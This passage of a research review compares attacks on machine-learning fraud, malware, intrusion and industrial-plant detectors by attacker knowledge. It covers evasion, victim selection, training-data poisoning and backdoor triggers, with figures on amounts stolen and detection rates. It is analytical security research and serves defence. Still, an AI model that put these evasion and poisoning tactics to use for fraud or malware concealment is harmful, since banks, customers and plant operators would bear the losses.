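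Having the detector's training data usually lowered the attacker's evasion rate. With the 20-payment strategy, the rate fell from 63% to 57% against the random forest and from 54% to 45% against active learning, but rose from 85% to 89% against the neural network. Since the attacker could have ignored the extra data, the drop must come from how the surrogate used it. One possible reason is that the older dataset covered 20 months and the newer one only five.

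Black-box attacks were often detected despite a high evasion rate. The random forest flagged at least one payment in 93% of the 20-payment attacks and 68% of the 5-payment attacks. Carminati and colleagues conclude that the method would be very risky for a real thief. By contrast, no detector flagged any white-box attack.

### Money stolen

The white-box rate of 100% is partly a result of the design, because the attacker submits only payments that have already passed their own copy of the detector. This attacker submitted 32% of the planned frauds against the random forest in the 5-payment strategy, while the black-box attacker submitted 70%. The amount of money stolen reflects both the frauds that the bank caught and those that the attacker never attempted.

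The next table gives the takings in millions of euros, with the black-box figure first and the white-box figure second.

| Detector | 20 payments of €2,500 | 10 payments of €10,000 | 5 payments of €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.65 / 1.58 | 2.72 / 4.98 | 8.08 / 7.70 |
| Neural network | 1.59 / 2.53 | 6.36 / 10.92 | 13.95 / 18.24 |
| XGBoost | 1.27 / 2.38 | 5.11 / 9.13 | 13.38 / 17.57 |
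| Logistic regression | 2.33 / 3.99 | 7.87 / 15.83 | 16.19 / 23.20 |
| Active learning | 0.34 / 1.20 | 2.33 / 5.06 | 11.77 / 6.65 |
| BankSealer | 2.14 / 3.89 | 5.72 / 3.52 | 11.67 / 5.28 |

With 20 small payments, full knowledge multiplied the amount stolen by 1.6 to 3.5. With 10 payments, it multiplied the amount by 1.7 to 2.2, except against BankSealer, where the white-box attacker stole 38% less. With 5 large payments, full knowledge increased the amount stolen by 31% to 43% against three detectors and reduced it against the other three.

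The white-box attacker sometimes stole less than the black-box attacker because Carminati and colleagues tuned the white-box attack so that the bank would never detect it. Against the random forest in the 5-payment strategy, the black-box attacker stole €8.08 million with 68% of the attacks detected, while the white-box attacker stole €7.70 million with none detected. An attacker with white-box knowledge could have accepted more risk and copied the black-box attacker's payments. The white-box figures therefore show how much a thief can take without being noticed. They are not an upper limit on the bank's losses, although Carminati and colleagues use them as one.

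Carminati and colleagues conclude that only full knowledge of the detector helps an attacker much. The amounts stolen mostly support this conclusion for partial knowledge. The grey-box attacker, who knew the features, stole more than the black-box attacker in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the median gain was only 6%. Active learning was the exception, with gains of 47% and 60% in two of the strategies. Access to the training data increased the amount stolen by 6% to 34% in the 10-payment strategy and reduced it by 15% to 27% in the 5-payment strategy. The share of planned frauds that the surrogate let through also rose from 50% to 56% in the 10-payment strategy and fell from 70% to 60% in the 5-payment strategy, so much of the difference probably comes from how strict the surrogate was.

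The white-box attacker gains the training data, features, algorithm, parameters and full history all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them makes full knowledge valuable. Nobody tested an attacker who had the training data and the features but not the parameters, and such an attacker might do nearly as well as the white-box one.

The black-box attacker was also unusually well informed, with a large dataset from the same bank and a month of the victim's payments. That may be why knowing the features added so little. Carminati and colleagues consider the dataset the hardest part for a real thief to get, and they had no second bank on which to test whether another bank's data would work.

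### Choosing which customers to rob

A thief with many stolen logins can also choose which customers to target. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker could predict which customers a detector protects badly. The study used data from an e-commerce platform rather than a bank, and kept only the 6,405 customers with at least 30 purchases.

The attacker has grey-box access. They know the features and the kind of algorithm but not the parameters or the training data, and they cannot query the detector. They watch the purchases on a set of compromised accounts, train a surrogate detector on them, and insert simulated frauds to measure how much money gets past the surrogate on each account. They then train a second model to predict that amount from a customer's ordinary spending, rank new customers by the prediction, and steal from the top 100.

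The abstract reports that this selection raised the attacker's profit by 54%. The detailed results match that figure only when the attacker has the platform's data on all 6,405 customers. In that case, the average theft per customer rose from €2,747 with random victims to as much as €4,255. An attacker with data on 1,921 customers reached €3,602, a gain of 31%, and one with data on 320 customers gained at most 26%. A thief who has compromised a few hundred accounts thus gets about half the benefit of having the platform's own records.

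Choosing victims mattered less than designing the purchases well. When victims were chosen at random, thieves who also picked purchase details at random stole €215 per customer, while those who used the surrogate to adjust the details stole €2,747. Customers' vulnerability scores were associated with the size and variability of their purchases and the time between them. Doytshman and colleagues suggest that platforms could compute the same scores and give vulnerable customers extra checks.

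### Learning from accepted and blocked payments

In all the attacks described so far, the thief had the victim's payment history. In FRAUD-RLA, an attack that Lunghi and colleagues published in 2025, the thief has neither that history nor a stolen dataset. The thief has black-box access to the trained model, but can query it with real payments and see at once whether the detector accepts or blocks each one. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to make choices that earn more reward. An accepted payment earns a reward of 1 and a blocked payment earns nothing.

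The most useful test used synthetic card data, whose features keep their meaning. Lunghi and colleagues compared FRAUD-RLA with thieves who imitated a sample of genuine payments and did not learn from feedback. The table gives the average share of frauds that got past the detector over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. "History hidden" means the thief neither knew nor controlled the features computed from the past payments of the customer and the shop terminal.

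| Detector and thief's control | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 4,000 attempts | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features controlled | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest, history hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, all features controlled | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network, history hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The two detectors missed almost the same share of ordinary fraud, 18% and 19%. But a thief who couldn't see the payment history learned to get past the neural network nearly every time and made almost no progress against the random forest. Random forests also held up better in the experiments of Carminati and colleagues. Features computed from past payments can therefore protect a bank well against a thief who doesn't know them, but only if the model relies on them in a way that the thief can't offset by changing the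 amount and other details under the thief's control.

On a widely used set of real card payments, FRAUD-RLA did better against the random forest. When the thief controlled a quarter of the features and did not know half of them, 64% of 4,000 attempts passed, compared with 34% for imitation. But the data's publisher had replaced most features with anonymous mixtures of the originals, so nobody can tell what a real thief would have to do to set them. Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones the thief controlled.

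The reward also does not depend on the amount of the payment. A payment of €5 earns the same reward as one of €5,000, so a high success rate need not mean a large theft. Thousands of attempts are also a lot for someone who may lose a card each time. With the history hidden, the random forest blocked about three of every four payments from the start.

Immediate feedback is another assumption that helps the attacker, since banks also review payments later and retrain their models. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that a thief with unlimited cards could use each one once and move on before the later review or retraining mattered, but they do not know how many cards a realistic attack would need. The 2025 experiments did not model delayed verdicts, and Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any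 real system.

They defend leaving out the payment history by citing evidence that, in real fraud, most thieves do not seem to consider the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card.

### White-box attacks under the rules of real payments

White-box attacks on fraud data can look very effective if the attacker may change any number the model receives. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic-regression detector trained on the same anonymised card payments, and the share of frauds it caught fell from 92% to 56%. In one published example, the attack changed each of the 28 anonymous features by 2.2 and lowered the amount from €19.73 to €17.53. A thief can lower the amount but has no known way to make the other 28 changes.

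Their result is not a reliable upper limit either. The detection rate stopped falling at 56% however far they moved the features. In a model based on a weighted sum, larger changes in the right direction should keep lowering the score until every fraud goes undetected, so the 56% floor probably comes from how they implemented the attack.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much such results depend on the rules. They ran a white-box gradient attack on neural networks trained on four public datasets, and counted how many records changed label while remaining valid. In one version, they let the attack change anything and discarded invalid records afterwards. In another, they repaired each record after every step, so the search stayed close to valid records. A third version added a list of features the attacker could change.

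| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, and only some features changeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults (Lending Club) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online card fraud (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card fraud (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The counts are averages over three runs. They include labels that changed in either direction, so they are not evasion rates. The attack changed no labels in the fourth dataset, the anonymised card data, which has no meaningful rules to enforce.

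The jump from 3.7 to 2,832.3 comes from the loan data. A loan's monthly instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term, and an attack that ignores this formula nearly always produces an impossible loan. Once the attack recalculated the instalment at every step, it produced thousands of valid changes. Limiting the attacker to features such as the loan amount and stated income left the number of changed labels at about 2,830 and only removed the invalid records among them. The model relied heavily on facts that borrowers report about themselves.

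On the IEEE-CIS card fraud data, an attacker who knew every parameter of the model and could change any feature cut detection quality from 0.433 to 0.075, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the same knowledge but access only to the features that a payer might plausibly control, the attacker cut quality only to 0.412, because they could not change most of the features that revealed fraud.

This probably understates what a card thief could do, because the attack could never turn one category into another. It could move each value by at most 0.1, and the data represent each category as a row of zeros with a single one, so the repair step always restored the original category. A real thief can buy a different kind of product. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on changes is a stress test and doesn't represent an attacker's costs.

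*FraudBench* also tested a black-box attack that queried the neural network for scores. Without any rules on valid records, it did nearly as much damage as the white-box attack. Quality fell to 0.109 instead of 0.075 on IEEE-CIS, and to 0.121 instead of 0.105 on the loan data. In these tests, control over the right features mattered much more than access to the model's parameters rather than just its scores. However, *FraudBench* treats each record as a separate row and does not recompute the customer's totals after each fraud. Carminati and colleagues did recompute them, so their older experiment better models a thief who has to send several payments from one account.

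## Experiments on malware and intrusion detectors

A malware author writes the whole file, whereas a card thief chooses little more than the amount and time of a payment. The malware author can therefore add code, text or permission requests solely to change the features a detector measures. The main restriction is that the program must still run and do its damage.

Malware experiments that give attackers different levels of access are hard to compare because they often also differ in what the attacker may change. White-box attacks often work in feature space, where they alter the numbers computed from a program without building a program that would produce them. Black-box attacks more often work in problem space, on real programs. If the white-box attack succeeds more often, the cause could be better knowledge or looser limits on the changes. The number of tries can differ too, since a black-box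 attacker may have only a few hundred queries or none. To measure the effect of knowledge alone, an experiment has to give every attacker the same target, the same permitted changes and a similar number of tries.

### PDF files and Android apps

In an early study of attackers with different knowledge, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) listed realistic evasion scenarios and adapted known attacks to them. They tested the attacks on PDFrate, a deployed detector of malicious PDF files that uses a random forest. According to Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, the study compared a white-box attack that follows a gradient with a black-box attack that imitates legitimate files. Even simple attacks substantially lowered PDFrate's scores and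 accuracy, and the defence originally proposed for it worked only when the attack exactly matched the expected one. In a doctoral thesis, Šrndić reports that an attacker who could alter only part of the feature set still disguised malware with a high success rate.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, divided attackers' knowledge into finer levels. They attacked Drebin, a detector that lists the permissions an Android app requests, the system functions it calls, the network addresses in its code and similar items. Each item is a feature with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. A linear model adds up the weights of the items present and flags the app if the total reaches a threshold.

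| Attacker | Knowledge | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort | None | Leaves the malware unchanged |
| Obfuscation | None | Scrambles the code with DexGuard, a commercial tool for protecting apps |
| Mimicry | Features and similar data | Makes the app's features resemble those of legitimate apps |
| Limited knowledge | Features, similar data and the learning algorithm | Changes the features with the largest weights in a surrogate |
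| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the parameters | Changes the features with the largest weights in Drebin itself |

Demontis and colleagues set the threshold so that Drebin wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate apps. Obfuscation never pushed the detection rate below 90%. An attacker with perfect knowledge could lower it to 60% by changing two features. Mimicry was less effective than the attacks based on weights. They plot the mimicry and limited-knowledge results as curves and do not state the rates.

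The gap of at least 30 percentage points between obfuscation and perfect knowledge cannot be attributed to the attacker's knowledge alone. DexGuard rewrote real apps and was not targeted at Drebin, whereas the perfect-knowledge attack edited a list of ones and zeros representing each app. The obfuscated malware also came from a different collection.

The three informed attackers are much easier to compare because only their estimates of the weights differed. All of them edited the same list under the same limit on the number of changes, and none queried the detector. The attacker with limited knowledge did well enough that Demontis and colleagues group it with the perfect-knowledge attacker when they concede that even their own hardened detector performs unsatisfactorily. However, this attacker had an advantage, because the surrogate's training set had 30,000 apps, as many as Drebin's, and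 came from the same collection.

Perfect knowledge was so useful because Drebin relied heavily on a few features. Changing one of the most important features lowered the score by about 2.5. The hardened version caps every weight, which limited the effect of a single change to about 0.5. The perfect-knowledge attacker then needed fifteen changes to bring detection down to 60%. Making that many changes to a real app is also more likely to break it. Adding an unused permission is easy, but removing a function call means hiding or replacing code that the malware needs.

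### A white-box and a black-box attack on the same detector

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to keep up as malware changes. AdvDA turns each program into an image, which a neural network classifies. In each of five monthly rounds with malware from 2024, the researchers retrained AdvDA on older labelled files plus 500 recent ones and tested it on the following month's malware. They used thresholds that allowed false alarms on 0.5%, 1% and 2% of legitimate programs.

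The white-box attacker knew the architecture and parameters and used the gradient to alter the image. The attack could change the brightness of every pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255 in a weaker version and at most 8 in a stronger one. The experiment did not require the attacker to turn the altered image back into a program.

The black-box attacker used MalGuise, which reroutes some of a real program's internal calls without changing what the program does. The attacker received a score for every query and also knew that the detector worked on images, so the access was, strictly speaking, slightly grey-box. The search ran for up to six rounds of 40 tries and could make the file at most 5% larger.

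Before any defence was applied, the white-box attack succeeded every time and the black-box attack 12.9% of the time. This 87-point difference cannot be attributed to knowledge of the parameters alone, because the attackers also differed in the changes they could make and the number of tries they had. The white-box attacker could alter every pixel of an image, which malware authors cannot do because the result would normally not correspond to a working program. Li and colleagues could have separated these causes by testing a white-box attacker limited to MalGuise's changes and a black-box attacker allowed to alter pixels, but they ran neither test.

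They attribute the low black-box rate to the changes MalGuise makes rather than to the attacker's knowledge. MalGuise alters small parts of a file, and these changes barely affect a network that looks for large patterns in an image. They also ran MalGuise against MalConv, a detector that reads the raw bytes of a file, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker's success therefore depended heavily on the detector, even with the same access.

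The researchers then retrained AdvDA on altered examples, a defence known as adversarial training. They trained some versions on altered pixels and others on programs that MalGuise had modified. The table shows the most robust pixel-trained version at each strength and both program-trained versions. The attack columns give success rates on malware that every version detected before the attack, averaged over the five months and three thresholds.

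| Training examples | Stronger white-box attack | Black-box attack | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered examples | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Weakly altered pixels | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Strongly altered pixels | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Recent programs altered by MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Recent and older programs altered by MalGuise | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

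Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other. Training on altered programs left the detector completely vulnerable to pixel changes. Against the six versions trained on pixel changes, the black-box attack succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time. These rates varied so much from month to month that none is clearly different from the 12.9% rate against the undefended detector.

One result also shows that a white-box test can miss the worst case. Against the version trained on weakly altered pixels, the weaker white-box attack succeeded 3.2% of the time and the black-box attack, MalGuise, 13.8%. MalGuise did better because it could make large changes in a few places, which the limit on pixels ruled out for the white-box attack. A white-box test therefore gives an upper bound only for attackers bound by the same limits on their changes.

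The defences also had drawbacks. Training on strongly altered pixels reduced the share of ordinary malware that the detector caught from 70% to 58%. Adding older programs altered by MalGuise cut that share to 31% and took about 77 times as long as normal training, but gave an improvement of two points over using recent programs alone. Li and colleagues suggest running differently trained detectors side by side and flagging a file if any of them detects malware, but they have not tested how many false alarms this would cause.

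### White-box tests on network traffic

Studies of network intrusion detectors often test only a white-box attacker in feature space. These studies can compare detectors but cannot show how much the attacker's knowledge affects the results. A recent example is *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), which reports about 2,200 experiments on a public collection of recorded traffic, using neural networks with one to five hidden layers and between 12 and 123 features.

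Smaller networks resisted the attacks better. The recommended design has one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. When the attacker could shift each feature by up to 0.5, which is half a standard deviation for the numerical features, fewer than 30% of the altered records changed label with this design. With two deeper ReLU networks that used all 123 features, more than 50% and 60% changed label, even after adversarial training. These percentages include any change from a correct label to a wrong one, so they are not evasion rates.

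elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. Where the function outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, which gives the attack less guidance. This may make the small network look safer than it is. An attacker who queries the detector for scores, or computes the changes on a surrogate with a smoother function, does not need the detector's gradient at all. The experiments did not include such an attacker.

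elShehaby and Matrawy did not check whether real traffic could produce the altered records. Features of a network connection depend on each other, so an attacker cannot set each one independently. The researchers acknowledge this. They also call white-box access to a deployed intrusion detector highly unrealistic, but they chose it as a harsh test.

### Why attacks fail to transfer

An attacker who relies on a surrogate has to guess how the defender built the real detector. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) measured how much it matters if the attacker guesses wrong about dataset sources, model architecture or balance, the three properties that DUMB stands for. Balance is the proportion of training examples in each class. The surrogate can match or differ from the target in each property, which gives eight combinations.

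They tested all eight on image classifiers that told bicycles from motorcycles, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Google and another through Bing. They trained 72 models using three architectures, AlexNet, ResNet and VGG, with the smaller class making up between 20% and 50% of the training images. They then used seven attacks to alter images against one model and tested the altered images on the others.

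A mismatch in architecture hurt the attacks most. They did better whenever surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if the data source and class balance differed, and Alecci and colleagues describe them as almost unsuccessful when the architectures differed. The most effective attack, designed for transfer, succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight combinations on the men-and-women task. Similarly, in the bank fraud experiments, most frauds altered to pass a neural network failed against a random forest.

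Class balance also mattered, but its effect depended on which class the attacker was imitating. When the target was trained on 20% men and 80% women, the best attack reliably made it mistake men for women, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data. Making it mistake women for men was extremely difficult. Malicious inputs are usually the rare class in security data, so an attacker disguising them as benign normally has the easier task. A security team can offset some of this advantage by lowering the detector's threshold, though the image experiments did not test that.

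The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Because the sources differ in both cases, the comparison can show that one mismatch is worse than another, but not how much attacks weaken when the sources differ rather than match. They report a statistically significant difference for the cats-and-dogs task, although they describe its two curves as almost overlapping and see a clearer gap for men and women.

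The researchers also tried six crude changes that require no model, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. These beat the computed attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly when the attacker's surrogate and the target had different architectures. An elaborate surrogate may therefore not be worth the effort for an attacker who knows little about the target.

DUMB controls for both of the usual confounds. Every computed attack altered pixels, had to meet the same minimum similarity to the original picture, and made no queries to the target. But an attacker can edit the pixels of a digital picture directly, so the experiments leave out the difficulty of turning new feature values into a working program.

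Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, used real programs to test whether evasion attacks transfer between detectors. Their attacker has full knowledge of one malware detector and uses that knowledge to choose which features to change. The attacker then rebuilds the malware, for example by adding code that never runs, and tries it on other detectors. The attacker knows only how some of these detectors extract their features, and doesn't know even this about the rest.

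They chose the features by multiplying how far each one could move the score by the number of samples in which it pushed the score unusually far towards "malicious". Attacks transferred when the two detectors relied on many of the same high-ranking features. So for malware, sharing features with the target may matter as much as sharing its architecture. The contestants in *Against All Odds* who tested changes on their own Ember models relied on the same kind of overlap.

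The modified malware cut the detection rates of four machine-learning detectors by 91.75% on average. It also evaded an average of 36.69 of the 60 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many products at once. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many engines missed the original files. In one example from Sun and colleagues, 39 of 67 engines flagged an app before the change and 33 afterwards, so most of the engines that missed the modified version had also missed the original.

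### Industrial plants, where reading and altering come apart

An intruder in a water plant may be able to read every sensor but alter only a few. Erba and colleagues tested how much this limit matters using two datasets, one from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and the other from a real test plant with 82. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. An attack on the pumps or valves changes how the readings relate to one another, so the network reproduces them poorly, and the detector raises an alarm once the error passes a threshold.

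The intruder wants to hide such an attack by sending false readings to the control room. The researchers tried three methods:

- **Replay:** the intruder sends recordings of normal readings from an earlier day and needs to know nothing about the detector.
- **White-box:** the intruder has a copy of the detector and keeps changing the readings that produce the largest errors until the total falls below the threshold.
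- **Black-box:** the intruder records normal traffic, trains an autoencoder on it and uses it to make the abnormal readings look normal. They know only that the detector uses deep learning and make no queries, because a failed query could raise the alarm.

The table gives the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged, first for the simulated network and then for the test plant. Without concealment, the detector flagged 60% of these steps in the simulated network and 68% in the test plant. A controller is a small computer that runs one part of the plant and reports on its sensors.

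| Intruder's access to the sensors | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and alters all | 0% / 7% | 14% / 7% | 14% / 31% |
| Reads all, alters those of one controller | 36% / 64% | 34% / 12% | 34% / 36% |
| Reads and alters only those of one controller | Same as above | Same as above | 39% / 45% |

Comparing the white-box and black-box columns shows how much a copy of the detector helped the intruder. In the simulated network, it made no difference. In the test plant, it lowered detection by 24 percentage points, both when the intruder could alter every sensor and when they could alter only those of one controller. The comparison mostly isolates the effect of the copy, since both intruders falsify the same sensor readings. The white-box intruder could also test up to 200 or 300 changes per time step in private, but that ability comes with having a copy.

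Control over the sensors mattered most for replay. An intruder who controlled all the sensors but knew nothing about the detector did at least as well with replay as one who knew everything about it. A white-box intruder could have used replay too, so this result reflects the limits of the white-box search. In the test plant, an intruder with only one controller could hide almost nothing by replay, because the recorded readings contradicted the genuine ones from the other sensors. In the simulated network, where the intruder could pick individual sensors, replay generally made detection more likely until the intruder controlled 40 of the 43.

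The black-box intruder did another 5 points worse in the simulated network and 9 points worse in the test plant when unable to read the other sensors. Erba and colleagues say the white-box results stay the same in this case. This is difficult to accept, because the white-box method needs the detector's total error, which the intruder cannot calculate without the readings from every sensor.

The black-box intruder did not need much data. With a random 5% of the normal recordings from the simulated network, detection rose only from 14% to 22%. For the test plant, 5% was about 16 hours of operation, but the paper's main text gives a detection rate of 24% and its appendix gives 50% for the same result. If the higher figure is correct, the intruder lost about half of the benefit of concealment by using the small sample.

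Black-box concealment also worked on detectors with other architectures. Erba and colleagues used the same autoencoder against two other kinds of neural network trained on the simulated data. It was about as effective against one as against the original detector, and more effective against the other. This differs from the DUMB results, probably because the intruder relied on what the autoencoder had learned about normal operation, which every detector of this type has to accept, rather than searching for a particular model's weak points.

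Finally, the researchers ran the detector live in the test plant and repeated five physical attacks from the earlier data. The detector caught four of the attacks without concealment, but none with either white-box or black-box concealment. The researchers simulated the falsified readings rather than breaking into the plant's network, and they assumed that the intruder could alter every sensor. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of readings, well within the plant's ten-second reporting interval.

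## Attackers who take part in training

In the experiments described so far, the detector was already trained and the attacker could change only its inputs. An attacker who takes part in training can change what the detector learns, and can do so from four main positions.

| Position | What the attacker can know | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who can read the training set | The examples and labels, and the features if the company stores them | Nothing |
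| Employee who can change data or labels | Anything from a few case files to the whole training set | Every record or label that their permissions cover |
| Supplier of data or of a pre-trained model | Their own data, or the model as they deliver it | The data they supply, or the whole model and the file that contains it |
| Outsider whose inputs enter the next retraining | Perhaps only their own inputs and whether these passed | Their own inputs, but not the labels |

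Most of the experiments below test outsiders and data suppliers who have no control over labels. An employee who can change labels has more power. For example, a fraud investigator needs no technical skill to put a wrong label into the next training set by closing a real fraud as legitimate. Such an employee could also use every method open to an outsider, and so could achieve at least what the outsiders did.

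### Undetected frauds as training data

Banks retrain their detectors on recent payments, so a fraud that nobody notices enters the next training set labelled as legitimate. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a thief who exploits this for two months. The data are payments from an Italian bank, with synthetic frauds added.

The thief controls the accounts of 30 customers and has seen their earlier payments. In each round, the thief generates candidate payments, submits those that a surrogate model accepts, and waits for the bank to retrain its detector, which it does every one or two weeks. If the detector flags a payment, the bank blocks that account. If the payment passes, the thief then submits larger and more frequent ones.

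The black-box thief has older payments from the same bank and part of the victims' history. The grey-box thief also knows the detector's features and retraining schedule, and the white-box thief knows everything. The table gives the average amount stolen across three strategies, in thousands of euros, when the bank retrained the detector every two weeks. The second figure in each cell is the amount stolen after the bank adopted a countermeasure.

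| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 53 / 49 | 57 / 25 | 274 / 207 |
| Random forest | 55 / 4 | 81 / 14 | 294 / 89 |
| XGBoost | 187 / 1 | 158 / 0 | 424 / 102 |
| Logistic regression | 256 / 63 | 316 / 87 | 673 / 295 |
| Neural network | 267 / 114 | 276 / 97 | 502 / 326 |
| Support vector machine | 291 / 25 | 251 / 36 | 920 / 247 |

Without the countermeasure, the white-box thief, who had full knowledge, stole 1.9 to 5.4 times as much as the black-box thief, and the bank never caught him. Against the other two thieves, the bank caught a fraud on 53% to 91% of the accounts, but often only after losing money. Knowing only the features and the schedule helped much less. The grey-box thief, who had this knowledge, stole 49% more than the black-box thief against the random forest, but about 15% less against XGBoost and the support vector machine,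 a model that separates the two classes with a weighted sum. Partial knowledge also helped little in the evasion experiments of Carminati and colleagues.

These detectors flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate payments, far more than most banks could investigate. Carminati and colleagues, by comparison, let each detector flag 1% of all payments. A bank that could investigate fewer payments would have to raise its threshold, which would probably let more of the thief's payments through.

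The thief's takings grew by 21% to 128% a week on average, which Paladini and colleagues attribute to poisoning that shifts the detector's boundary in the thief's favour. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because none tested a detector trained without the accepted frauds. The thief also planned to increase the amounts and the number of payments each round, so the takings could have grown without poisoning.

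Another possible cause is the customer's payment history. As in the worked example, an accepted fraud enters that history and can make the next one less suspicious, even if the bank never retrains. The accepted frauds made up only about 0.01% to 0.04% of the payments in the dataset, and retraining every week instead of every two weeks made little difference in most tests. This suggests that the payment history mattered more than the retraining. Retraining frequency made a larger difference with the neural network, where the white-box thief stole €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000 to €555,000 with retraining every two weeks.

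As a countermeasure, the bank creates artificial frauds from genuine payments. It keeps the amount and time, which a thief can copy from the customer's habits, and changes details that are hard to copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection. It then takes the artificial frauds that fool the detector, adds them to the training set labelled as fraud, and retrains the detector.

The countermeasure nearly stopped the black-box and grey-box thieves when the detector used XGBoost. It also cut the amount the white-box thief stole by 18% to 84%, depending on the detector and strategy, even though that thief knew about it. Active learning benefited least, and in one black-box test the thief stole 32% more than before. The paper's introduction presents this figure as a decrease, but the results table shows an increase.

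False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. The test also favoured the defence, because the bank built its artificial frauds around the same kind of thief that then attacked it. Two existing defences did not help consistently. One looks for outliers in the training data, but the thief imitates the customer, so these frauds are not outliers.

### Poisoning aimed at one malicious app

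A malware author can also influence a detector's training before releasing anything malicious. Suciu and colleagues studied an attacker who wants an Android malware detector to classify one particular malicious app as benign. The attacker leaves that app unchanged and releases harmless apps that share some of its features. Other people label the harmless apps as benign, and the detector learns to treat the shared features as less suspicious.

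The researchers ran 1,717 attacks on a copy of Drebin, the linear Android detector described earlier. Each attack could add at most 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set. The attacker tested each attack on a surrogate first and launched it only if it worked there.

| Attacker's limits | Worked on the surrogate | Worked on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
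| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Does not know the algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has 10% of the training set | 69% | 27% |
| Has only similar apps, half as many as in the training set | 36% | 29% |
| Has only similar apps, a tenth as many | 53% | 21% |
| Can change only the features in an app's manifest | 32% | 32% |

The manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, accounts for about 40% of the features. Hiding features from the attacker protected the detector far better than hiding the algorithm. As in the evasion experiments, attackers who had features hidden from them greatly overestimated their chances.

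The table also suggests that an employee with read-only access to the training data could help a poisoner. The attack worked 50% of the time with the real training set and 29% of the time with similar apps that the attacker had collected. Part of that gap may be due to size, because the attacker's set was only half as large. In the bank experiments, by contrast, a copy of the training data often did not help a thief who only wanted to evade the detector.

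The successful white-box attacks added 77 apps on average, less than 0.1% of the training set. The detector kept about 99% of its ordinary performance, so a routine accuracy check would probably not have revealed the attack. Of three existing defences, one rejected the entire training set, another found none of the added apps, and the third undid 15% of the attacks it faced.

The attack depends on other people labelling the added apps as benign. To test whether they would, the researchers built real apps by modifying manifests and submitted 19,632 of them to VirusTotal. They excluded 7,785 because VirusTotal now considered the original apps malicious. Of the remaining 11,847, 89% still passed as benign. An attacker who doesn't control the labels can therefore usually get the label they want, at least for small changes to a manifest.

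Control over the features mattered even more in another of their tests, on a model that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The attack succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker could influence many of the features computed from changes over time, and 5% when the attacker could influence only some of them.

### Backdoors in malware detectors

Unlike the attack on Drebin, which helps one app, a backdoor can help any malware that contains its trigger. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who adds a trigger to harmless files and submits them to the shared collections from which security companies take training data. Antivirus engines correctly label these files as harmless, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker later adds the trigger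 to malware to make the detector classify it as harmless.

They tested the attack on EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training. The table gives results for a detector based on decision trees, with the trigger in 1% of the training set, or 6,000 files. The last column covers only malware that a detector trained on clean data had caught, so it would be 100% without the attack. Every attacker knew the detector's features.

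| Attacker's other knowledge | Features in the trigger | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model and data | Any 8 of 2,351 | Under 3% |
| Training data and a surrogate, but not the model | Any 16 | About 18% |
| Can query the model for scores | Only 17 that the attacker can set in real files | 45% |
| Training data and a surrogate | Only the same 17 | 55% |
| A fifth of the training data and a surrogate | Only the same 17, set to common values | About 89% |

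The detector's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average in the full-access attacks. Severi and colleagues also attacked a neural network. When they had full access and put a trigger in 1% of the training files, the share of triggered malware the network detected fell to 5% with a 32-feature trigger and to 0.75% with a 128-feature one.

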